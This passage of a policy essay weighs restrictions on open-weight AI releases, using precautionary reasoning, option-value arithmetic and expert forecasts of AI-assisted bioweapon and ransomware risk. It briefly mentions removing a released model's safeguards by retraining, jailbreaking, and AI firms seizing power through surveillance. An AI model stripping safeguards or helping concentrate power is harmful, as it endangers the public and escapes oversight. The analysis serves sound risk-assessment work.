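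Gardiner thought one could reasonably argue that climate change meets these conditions. The possible damage was catastrophic and its probability partly unknown, while stabilising emissions would cost about 2 per cent of world output. The economist Thomas Schelling had calculated that, at this cost, Americans' income would double by 2062 instead of 2060.

A three-month delay for each frontier open release would have a similar effect, since users would get each improvement three months later. Most people might accept that to avoid a realistic chance of mass deaths. A permanent ban would instead keep widening the gap between what users have and what they could have had. Gardiner's conditions may therefore support a delay but not a ban.

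Even the climate example is in dispute. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) object that nobody knows in enough detail how to build an energy system without emissions, and that the attempt may carry catastrophic risks of its own. If so, the cheap and safe option that Gardiner's rule needs does not exist. Steel objects instead that Gardiner's version is arguably trivial, because almost any sensible rule recommends a precaution that is nearly free and sure to work. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule captures our intuitions about caution, and that a handful of practices from navigation match them better.

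Steel answers Sunstein with a demand for proportionality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides into two parts. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not both recommend a precaution and recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that the version can consistently recommend. To apply this, a government first sets a safety target, then looks for the weakest evidence requirement that still gives consistent advice.

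Suppose the precautionary principle is used to avoid both mass-casualty attacks and a permanent loss of democratic government. If any imaginable route to disaster counts as evidence, the principle is inconsistent, because it implies that open weights should be banned to prevent an attack and that they should not be banned because a ban might lead to tyranny. A stricter version might require a known route to disaster and test results that point to it. If tests suggest that a particular model could guide a biological attack, this version supports delaying its release by three months. It is consistent because nobody has similar evidence that such a delay leads to tyranny.

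Supporters of release have to meet the same standard. They could present publication as a precaution against concentrated power, but if the model tested badly, the principle would also be a reason not to publish it.

An efficient government would choose the delay over a ban, and DNA screening over either, if the less burdensome measure met the target. A delay alone may not meet it, because the model will be just as dangerous in three months unless defenders use the time to prepare. If only a lasting restriction would be enough, the government has to compare the danger of an attack with the danger of concentrated power.

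Some philosophers doubt that any refinement of the precautionary principle will work. Peterson argued in 2006 that every serious version conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice, and Stewart returns to this argument in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025). Defenders reply that Peterson assumed a complete list of outcomes that people can rank, and that decision-makers lack such a list when they turn to precaution.

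### Can lost benefits outweigh mass deaths?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Aldred's view that some outcomes are so bad that no possible gains can outweigh them. If a massacre is such an outcome, lost benefits could not outweigh it, and Sunstein's objection would be much weaker.

This is persuasive when the gains are company profits. But the benefits of open models may include a medicine found sooner or a hospital that keeps its systems running during an attack, so people may die whether or not the models are released. The possible deaths differ in number and likelihood, and people weigh such differences whenever they decide how to spend a health budget. Giving absolute priority to avoiding a massacre would also forbid most biological research, since most of it carries a small chance of leading to one.

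Caney, writing about climate change, objects to gambles in which the people who take the risk get nearly all the benefits and others suffer the harm. This is a fair objection to a developer's profits, but it applies less well to open weights as a whole, because their users include people in countries that could never train such models.

Another argument gives governments a stronger duty to avoid doing harm than to do good. This can count against regulation as well as for it because, as Steel points out, a regulation is itself a government action. Any deaths it caused would fall under the stronger duty, while preventing attacks would fall under the weaker one.

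### Is concentrated power a catastrophe too?

A government or company that used AI to make itself impossible to remove from power could do damage as lasting as a pandemic's. Amodei, whose company sells closed models, takes this risk seriously. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes him as arguing that some uses of AI for mass surveillance and propaganda should count as crimes against humanity. It also reports that he includes AI companies among those who might try to seize power.

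It is less clear that open weights make this outcome less likely. The essay calls open models one of the few checks on the leading companies' power, but adds that authoritarian governments already use DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance. Publishing a model also doesn't distribute the computers that run it. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. A state with that much hardware could run far more copies of an open model than its critics could.

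Release could also concentrate power. The essay's author fears that if open models make catastrophic attacks easy, global surveillance may be the only defence anyone has proposed. Someone who worries most about tyranny therefore has reason to fear both a permanent ban and a release that goes badly wrong.

### The same minimum of plausibility

Hopster, a philosopher, writes that nobody should take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful". The philosopher Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". The requirement does not call for a numerical probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Resnik distinguishes plausible threats from probable ones, and would judge plausibility by factors such as precedent, analogy and fit with what scientists already know.

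Both sides should have to meet the same minimum:

| Alleged harm | How it would happen | Closest precedent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty biological attack after a release | An open model supplies skills that an attacker lacks | Rare biological attacks, most with no deaths | Clear evidence that current models help people do the laboratory work |
| Severe hacking after a release | Attackers use a model such as GLM-5.3 to build exploits | Attacks with open AI agents, using unknown models | Evidence of how much damage the release added |
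| Weaker defence after a restriction | Closed models refuse to help defenders | Hugging Face in July 2026 | How often this happens, and what it costs |
| Lasting tyranny after a restriction | A few firms or officials control the only capable models | The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos, a distant one | Evidence that a particular restriction leads there |

All four harms are plausible in Resnik's sense. The smaller harms have closer precedents than the two catastrophes, and the case for taking either catastrophe seriously rests mainly on reasoning about what could happen. Anyone who accepts either the tyranny scenario or the biological one on that basis has no grounds for dismissing the other as speculation.

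Testers can measure whether a particular model helps with the steps of a biological attack, but no test could show that withholding that one model would make tyranny more likely. The evidence about concentrated power applies to permanent systems of control, such as a licensing office that can refuse any release for any length of time. A government that proposes such a system should have to explain who could overrule its decisions and when its powers would expire.

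## Irreversible release as a reason to shift the burden

A three-month delay is easier to defend than a permanent ban partly because the government can allow the release when the delay ends, whereas nobody can recall published weights. In 1974 economists worked out how to value being able to reverse a decision. Their result can justify keeping a model private for a while even when release looks beneficial on average, but it depends on conditions that often don't hold for open-weight models.

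### Forests, roads and the value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered developments that permanently change the environment, such as clear-cutting a redwood forest that people could otherwise use for recreation. The authorities don't yet know how much later visitors will value the forest. If they preserve it, they can still log it in ten years, but they can't undo logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

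Cost-benefit analysts often replace each unknown quantity with its average and pick the option with the highest total. Henry proved that this method leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for someone who cares only about average results. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) acknowledges having used it anyway, as generations of other analysts have.

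The method goes wrong because it treats next year's decision as if somebody had to make it today. Someone who waits will know more next year, and can then log the forest if it turns out to be worth little or keep it if it turns out to be precious. The gain from choosing after learning more is the option value of waiting, which environmental economists call quasi-option value. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

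The simplest version of the result applies to all-or-nothing choices, and publishing weights is close to being one. For other choices, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not always.

### A two-period example

Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, publishing the weights brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, publishing them causes a single loss of 150. Keeping the weights private brings no benefit or loss in either case.

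Releasing it now is worth, on average,

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3.

That is better than never releasing it, which is worth 0. Releasing it in the second period without learning anything first would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6, so an analyst who works only with averages would see no reason to wait.

Now suppose that tests during the first period will reveal whether the model is dangerous. The developer can then publish it only if it is safe, and waiting is worth

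0.9 × 10 = 9.

Waiting gives up an expected 9 in first-period benefits but avoids an expected loss of 15, so it is better than immediate release by 6.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing this advantage of waiting over release with the option value. The option value is the value of waiting with the prospect of learning (9) minus the value of waiting without it (0), so here it is 9. The option value can never be negative, but the advantage of waiting can. If a safe model brought benefits of 20 per period, immediate release would be worth 21 and waiting only 18, so the developer should release at once, even though a perfect test is on its way. Arrow and Fisher had already argued in their original article that irreversibility reduces the expected benefit of an action but does not rule it out.

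### Whether a delay teaches anything

If the tests reveal the truth only with probability *q*, and the developer keeps the model private when they don't, waiting is worth 9*q*. That exceeds the 3 from immediate release only when *q* is more than one third. If nobody learns anything during the delay, waiting loses that 3.

Real tests usually give an answer that may be wrong. Take a test that detects a dangerous model 60 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 5 per cent of the time. Waiting for its result and releasing the model if it passes is worth

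0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 150 = 2.55,

slightly less than releasing the model untested. With a test that detects 90 per cent of dangerous models, waiting is worth 7.05. Many of the studies that people cite about AI and biological weapons are closer to the weaker test, so a restrictor who asks for time should say what test will fill it.

The 1974 argument also assumes that people can learn about the danger without taking the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. If only development can supply the information, the case for some development gets stronger. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site contains oil. Fisher and Hanemann thought such cases were unusual for environmental damage, since biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down.

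Both kinds of learning matter for open-weight models. A developer can retrain a private copy as an attacker would, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But private tests reveal little about how many criminals would use the model or what outsiders would build with it. Experience with weaker open models supplies some of this information. People most want the information when a new model can do something that no earlier open model could, but past experience is less helpful in that case.

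*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies the idea to AI in general. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors will be unable to switch back. Every month without a disaster makes a disaster seem less likely, so the best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly, because its capacity for harm also grows faster.

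Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that society learns at the same speed however few sectors have adopted the technology, a choice they say they made mostly for simplicity. This assumption favours caution, because if people learned mainly from use, slow adoption would also mean slow learning. A developer also can't publish weights to one sector at a time, so any gradual adoption has to happen before the weights are public.

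### Staged release

OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019, when it published smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 before the full one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calls this the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. But each smaller version is itself an irreversible release, and people may learn little from a small model about abilities that only the large one has.

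Developers can avoid both problems by offering the finished model only through their own servers at first. Suppose hosted access in the example provides 6 of the 10 units of benefit in the first period and lets the developer stop any serious misuse. The value of waiting for a perfect test then rises from 9 to 0.9 × (6 + 10) = 14.4. The missing 4 units are the benefit to users who need the weights themselves, such as a hospital that can't send its records to another company.

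Hosted access shows a developer what customers ask for, including those who try to misuse the model. It doesn't show what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards and retraining the model, so the developer would have to test that separately during the hosted period.

A delay can also give defenders a head start, but in Commey's analysis, early access for selected defenders does this only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. In the baseline, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute. If a defender needs three months on average to put protection in place, the chance of being ready in time is about 14 per cent with a two-week window and about 74 per cent with a six-month window. These rates are illustrative, but they suggest that Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 could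 have done little by itself for defenders who were starting from nothing.

A company that sells access to its model has a financial reason to delay releasing the weights. In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a developer that keeps its model closed for another period earns money from customers and can still open it later. But the developer in that analysis considers only its own profits, and staying closed becomes less valuable once a rival openly releases a comparable model, because customers have less reason to pay.

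### If somebody else releases first

A rival's release also reduces the public value of waiting. Suppose that with probability *r* another developer publishes an equivalent model just after the first one decides to wait. If that happens, the value to the public is 3, the same as if the first developer had released its model. Waiting is therefore worth 9(1 − *r*) + 3*r*, and its advantage over release falls from 6 to 6(1 − *r*), which is zero if a rival is certain to publish.

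That calculation favours waiting by assuming that the rival publishes immediately. If the rival publishes an untested model at the start of the second period, the public has lost a period of benefits and faces the danger anyway, a result worth −6. Waiting is then worth 9(1 − *r*) − 6*r*, which beats immediate release only if *r* is below 40 per cent. For an American developer whose model only matches the best Chinese ones, *r* may well be higher than that over a few months. For one whose model is far ahead of every other open model, it probably isn't. A rule that covered all the leading developers would lower *r* for each of them.

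Commey points out that substitutes don't reach everyone at the same time. A state agency might steal a model's weights, buy access through intermediaries or train a copy on a hosted model's answers, while a small organisation defending its own network often can't do any of these. In Commey's baseline, defenders take about 1.43 years on average to find a substitute, and immediate release would raise a well-resourced attacker's chance of having the capability a year later by 39 percentage points, a defender's by 50, and that of an opportunistic criminal with no other source by 100.

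On these figures, withholding the weights hinders defenders more than the most capable attackers, but it hinders casual criminals most. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because the ranking of policies also depends on how much harm each group would do, how much protection defenders would add and how bad it is that nobody can recall released weights. Each of the four policies Commey compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, comes out best under some assumptions.

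### Does a mistaken release fade?

Supporters of release can argue that publishing the wrong model is less permanent than it looks, because although the files stay on the internet, few people will want them once a better open model is available.

In the example, suppose a better open model will replace this one after the first period. Suppose also that the harm would have been spread evenly over both periods, as it might be with fraud. The first release then adds only half the harm, and releasing now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 75 = 1.5. Waiting is worth nothing, because nobody will want the model by the time the tests are finished. If the harm is instead a single attack in the first period, the release adds all of it. Releasing now is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6, and the developer should never publish.

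The argument is therefore stronger for harms that accumulate than for a single disaster. It also requires the better model to be open, because attackers have no reason to stop using the old weights if the successor is closed and has strong safeguards. If the successor is open and more dangerous, the first developer's mistake matters less only because someone else's release has created a greater risk.

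### Delays that become permanent

Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. A regulator may keep extending a delay because officials expect more blame for a visible attack than for a medicine that nobody discovered. If a temporary delay has a probability *e* of becoming permanent, waiting for a perfect test is worth 9(1 − *e*), which is better than immediate release if *e* is below two thirds. If the test has only an even chance of giving an answer, waiting is better only if *e* is below one third. A delay that expires automatically is therefore worth more than one that lasts until an official ends it.

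In climate policy, people have used option value to argue both for acting early and for waiting. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, reports that the judge Richard Posner favours early cuts in emissions because they keep open the option of stopping global warming more cheaply later. Others want to wait, because nobody can recover money spent on cutting emissions. Sunstein concludes that the choice has to depend on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side.

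A short delay for one model causes few losses of this kind. A licensing system causes more, since companies will plan around it and developers may abandon open models. Sunstein also warns that the losses from keeping an option open may fall on the people least able to bear them. For open weights, these would include users in countries that can't train their own models.

### Cannot be undone, cannot be compensated

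The option-value argument requires only that waiting leaves a later choice open and publishing the weights does not. It is therefore compatible with some critics' objection that everything is irreversible. Sunstein agrees that in one sense everything is, because an afternoon spent playing tennis never comes back. The benefits that users lose during a delay are also gone for good, but the example already subtracts them.

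People who call a release irreversible often mean both that nobody can undo it and that nobody could compensate the victims. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes giving something up to keep an option open when a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, and guarding against the worst case when a harm could be catastrophic. The 2008 essay adds that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from a loss of money. Such things are not infinitely valuable, since people still make trade-offs involving them, but money doesn't replace them.

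An act that can be undone may cause a loss that can't be compensated, and the reverse:

| | Money can largely make up for the loss | Money cannot make up for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody can undo the act** | A start-up loses sales during a delay | A patient dies during a delay that the government later lifts |
| **Nobody can undo the act** | Thieves use a published model for fraud, and banks refund the victims | Somebody uses a published model to start a pandemic |

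Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, which is a reason to wait if more information will arrive soon. Nobody can compensate the dead either, so deaths should count heavily and should not be left to lawsuits afterwards, whether an open model, a closed model or a restriction causes them. Where money can repair the damage, compulsory insurance might work better than delay, even though the weights still can't be recalled.

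Treating the two properties as one can also lead to double counting. If the loss of 150 in the example already reflects how terrible the deaths would be, an analyst who increases it because the release is irreversible counts the deaths twice. Fisher and Hanemann likewise say option value is not a separate benefit to add to an analysis that already properly accounts for future learning.

### How courts treat irreversible projects

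American judges have had to decide whether irreversibility should change who bears the burden of proof. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects, including any irreversible use of resources, before going ahead with it. Sunstein's 2008 essay describes how some appeals courts used to presume irreparable damage whenever an agency had not done a proper study, so the agency needed a strong reason to proceed.

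The Supreme Court rejected the presumption of irreparable harm in environmental cases in 1987 and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides. It added that environmental damage is often permanent and that money can seldom remedy it. Two years later Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, gave a narrower reason for halting projects that lacked an environmental study. He reasoned that officials rarely tear down what they have built, so a study finished after construction has begun is unlikely to change anything.

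Breyer's reason applies more strongly to model weights, which nobody can recall after release. It supports putting the burden of production on the developer and keeping the weights private until the developer has supplied its evidence and a regulator has had a fixed time to examine it. It does not support putting the burden of persuasion on the developer too. If the results are still inconclusive once the useful tests are finished, waiting longer has no option value, and a restriction has to be justified by how bad the harm could be compared with the benefits lost. Anyone who wants to delay release further at that point should have to name the evidence still to come, say when it will arrive, and explain why nobody else is likely to publish an equivalent model first.

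## Expert judgment and forecasts as evidence

Anyone who wants to delay a release has to estimate how likely a disaster is, when better tests will arrive and how soon a rival will publish a similar model. Few past cases are similar enough to base those estimates on, so officials often ask specialists. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from them. It makes their opinions precise enough to compare and criticise, but it can't produce knowledge that none of them has.

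### How elicitation works

A good forecasting question specifies a date and an event that everybody would recognise if it happened. If two people each assign a 5 per cent chance to open models "enabling bioterrorism", one may be thinking of a failed attempt and the other of a million deaths.

Researchers usually ask for a range as well as a single figure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the IDEA protocol, in which each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the truth lies within the range. The experts then compare their numbers and reasons, and each answers again alone. Discussion can reveal that someone misread the question, or bring out a fact that only one person knew. It can also push people towards agreement for no good reason, so a narrower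 spread of answers afterwards doesn't prove that the group is closer to the truth.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 worked in a similar way. Half of its roughly 170 participants were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and half were specialists in the relevant risks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they made forecasts alone, discussed them with others of their own type, and could then revise them.

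Some questions are conditional. An expert might estimate the risk of an epidemic in 2028, and then estimate it again assuming that AI had passed a particular biology test by 2026. The difference between the two estimates shows how much the expert would learn about the risk from the test result, which isn't the same as how much danger the tested ability would cause. Passing a hard biology test would also suggest that AI was improving quickly at other things, and the expert may raise the forecast partly for that reason.

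Somebody then has to combine the experts' answers. If five experts put a risk at 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 10 per cent, the median (the middle answer) is 0.3 per cent and the mean is nearly 2.3 per cent. The mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimate, whose size has no effect on the median. If the threshold for restriction were 1 per cent, using the mean would lead to restriction and using the median would not.

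Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers are known to the researchers but not to them. With 20 such questions, about 18 of the true answers should fall inside a well-calibrated expert's 90 per cent ranges. If only 12 do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 2,000 tests. The method gives an expert with such a score little or no weight. It also rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can capture the truth with a wide enough range.

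The weights given to experts are only as reliable as the test questions used to set them. An engineer's accuracy in estimating how often known types of valve fail is a reasonable guide to how accurate the same engineer will be about a new valve. Test questions are harder to write for a kind of attack that nobody has carried out.

### The biorisk study

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the largest study, as of 2025, of expert opinion on how language models might help people use biological weapons. The study surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 per cent had a doctorate.

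The main question was how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached some capability, and several in which governments and companies had taken precautions.

| Scenario | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
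| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with proprietary models, defences against jailbreaking (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. Oddly, the median expert was slightly more worried by a good score on a troubleshooting test than by half of untrained people being able to make influenza virus. The gap may be noise, in which case differences of a quarter of a percentage point mean little.

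The experts forecast the fall from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent for a package of measures, so supporters of restriction can't cite it as the benefit of keeping weights private. One of those measures, screening DNA orders, works whether or not weights are public. Keeping weights private also makes the defences against jailbreaking hard to remove, so these two measures may reduce risk much more together than separately.

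Most of the experts surveyed expected AI to match the best team on the virology test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

That mistake affects the 0.3 per cent baseline, which should be an average over futures where AI passes the test and futures where it doesn't. An expert who puts the risk at 1.5 per cent if AI passes and 0.3 per cent overall must think AI has at most a 20 per cent chance of passing, because 0.2 × 1.5 is already 0.3. Group medians need not follow this arithmetic exactly, but it suggests that news of o3's score should have moved the forecast most of the way to 1.5 per cent.

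A later panel gave a lower forecast. In connection with the 2025 laboratory trial, in which models gave beginners no clear advantage, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before they knew the trial's results, their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, even though the definition of the event now also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two panels were made up of different people, so the comparison is rough, but experts may react less to news than they predict they will.

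The estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 respondents put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, 200 times as high. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 per cent and the spread narrowed considerably, though some of this change may have come from respondents moving towards one another's forecasts.

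Neither survey isolates the risk from publishing a model's weights. The event includes laboratory accidents, which may have nothing to do with AI, and attacks planned with closed models.

### A model of cybercrime

The damage AI will add to cybercrime is hard to judge in one step, so Murray and colleagues, a team led by the non-profit SaferAI, split the question into smaller ones. They began with nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, and defined each by the attacker, the target and the method. Human experts estimated the effect of AI on one of the nine, in which a moderately skilled group attacks small businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

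The yearly damage from an attack of this kind is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. In an invented example, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed and each success does $200,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. To succeed, attackers must get in, run their software, spread through the network and so on, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. Experts estimate the chance of each step, given success at the one before.

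The researchers then used records of past attacks to set a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. A specialist reviewed the baseline.

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to help estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. The experts estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. They gave their final estimates after a workshop led by superforecasters.

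Finally, a computer repeatedly chose one expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values together. Every expert was equally likely to be chosen, so more accurate experts did not count for more. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses.

Because the four quantities are multiplied together, modest disagreements about each one produce large disagreements about the damage. If one expert thinks AI raises each quantity by 20 per cent and another thinks it doubles each, the first expert's estimates imply roughly twice the damage and the second's imply sixteen times. Murray and colleagues found that the experts differed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and differed more as the AI became more capable. Some experts also made plain mistakes. One put a quantity at a third of its baseline, apparently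 without noticing, and another gave the same answer at all five levels.

The team could not ask people to judge all nine scenarios, so it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts for the others. In these results, the AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It seemed to lower the damage in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. On the one scenario that people also judged, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities, but the people expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

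AI forecasters have since improved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in 2026 the best systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on a standard question set. This result makes simulated experts easier to defend on questions that can be scored soon, but it is weaker support for using them to guess how many more criminals a new model will attract.

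Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could find exactly where they disagree, and the method does that well. It can't yet settle a dispute about open weights, because it compares attackers who have unrestricted AI with attackers who have none. To decide on a release, people need to compare publishing one more model with keeping it private, given what attackers can already use. The calculation also leaves out most of what defenders might do with AI in response.

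### The case against using the numbers

Kapoor, who led the work on marginal risk, and his fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan think governments should not base policy on such forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a democratic government owes people reasons when it limits their freedom, and that a probability estimate does not count as one. Restrictions on open models are one of their examples. The people and companies who would lose from a restriction could fairly ask how forecasters arrived at the probability.

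Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify an estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and reject all three. One is to use past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but human extinction through AI resembles nothing in the record. Another is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the rate of asteroid impacts larger than any they have seen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

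In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds, although they had spent months trying to persuade one another with money at stake.

A forecaster's good record on other questions adds little support to their forecasts of AI risk. Someone who predicts elections well isn't necessarily credible about an alien landing. Ordinary scoring also barely detects a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, for the better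 forecaster to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score.

They suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the field and because one scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. They conclude that it is rational for a forecaster with a wide range of estimates to report the high end, but this is doubtful. The best report under that rule is the forecaster's average, which is justifiably near the top when the range is lopsided. For example, someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 per cent should report about 0.5 per cent.

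The criticism is stronger for some risks than for others. Ransomware has thousands of past cases, so a model like SaferAI's uses real data for its baseline, even if not for its estimate of AI's effect. There is some historical data on epidemics and laboratory accidents, but none on human extinction. Most proposals to restrict open-weight models don't depend on the risk of extinction.

Officials also can't avoid judging probabilities. A government that allows a release because the danger is "negligible" has made an estimate without giving a number, and people interpret "negligible" differently. If no forecast of catastrophe deserves trust, then a confident forecast that restricting open models would do more harm than good doesn't deserve it either.

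Forecasts can be useful for events with no close precedent. On the website Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. But these forecasters, unlike those of an AI-enabled epidemic, had fresh news every day and learned within weeks whether they were right.

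### Ten quiet years

Experience would be slow to correct a wrong forecast, because ten years without such an epidemic are likely under either of the two main figures in the 2025 biorisk study. The chance is 97 per cent (0.997¹⁰) if the yearly risk is 0.3 per cent, and 86 per cent (0.985¹⁰) if it is 1.5 per cent.

By Bayes' rule, someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would assign the lower one a probability of 53 per cent after the decade. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 243 quiet years, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

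An epidemic in the first year would be stronger evidence, but not enough to settle the matter. It would be five times as likely under the higher rate, so it would raise the probability that the higher rate is correct from 50 to 83 per cent. Someone who had forecast 0.3 per cent could still reasonably attribute the epidemic to bad luck.

### What can be scored

Researchers can score the shorter-term predictions behind a forecast of catastrophe, such as what the next models will be able to do and how much they will help a beginner. The results so far don't show that any one kind of forecaster is more accurate.

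By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

The 2025 laboratory trial was a sharper test, because the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions before the results were out:

| | Success with the internet only | Success with models too |
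|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups expected the models to help more than they did. Virologists, who know the laboratory work best, overestimated the help the most, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The biosecurity experts' error fell between those of the other two groups. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups could be due to chance.

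Forecasts of AI progress itself usually erred in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

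Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but two of his five formal forecasts were still much too low. He expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

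Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and fairly close on most other tests. The clear exception was Cybench, one of the two hacking benchmarks in SaferAI's model, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most people have so far been right to expect little effect on employment and economic output.

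Forecasters have therefore tended to expect models to pass tests later than they actually did and, in the one good trial, to overestimate how much the models would help people do something difficult. These errors have opposite effects on estimates of the risk from open weights. Dangerous abilities arrive earlier than the experts assumed, but each adds less danger because the link between test scores and practical success is weaker. Nobody knows which error is larger, so Todd's findings do not justify scaling up every forecast of harm.

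They also complicate Cooke's method, because superforecasters would get the most weight if the test questions were about laboratory work, and AI experts would if they were about AI progress. The choice of questions could matter a great deal. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the 2022 tournament the median biorisk expert put the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.01 per cent.

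The Forecasting Research Institute identified the fifth of its respondents who had best predicted the trial and related outcomes. Their median estimate of the probability of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for all respondents. Despite their skill at predicting the trial, these 15 people still disagreed widely about the larger risk.

### What a forecast can justify

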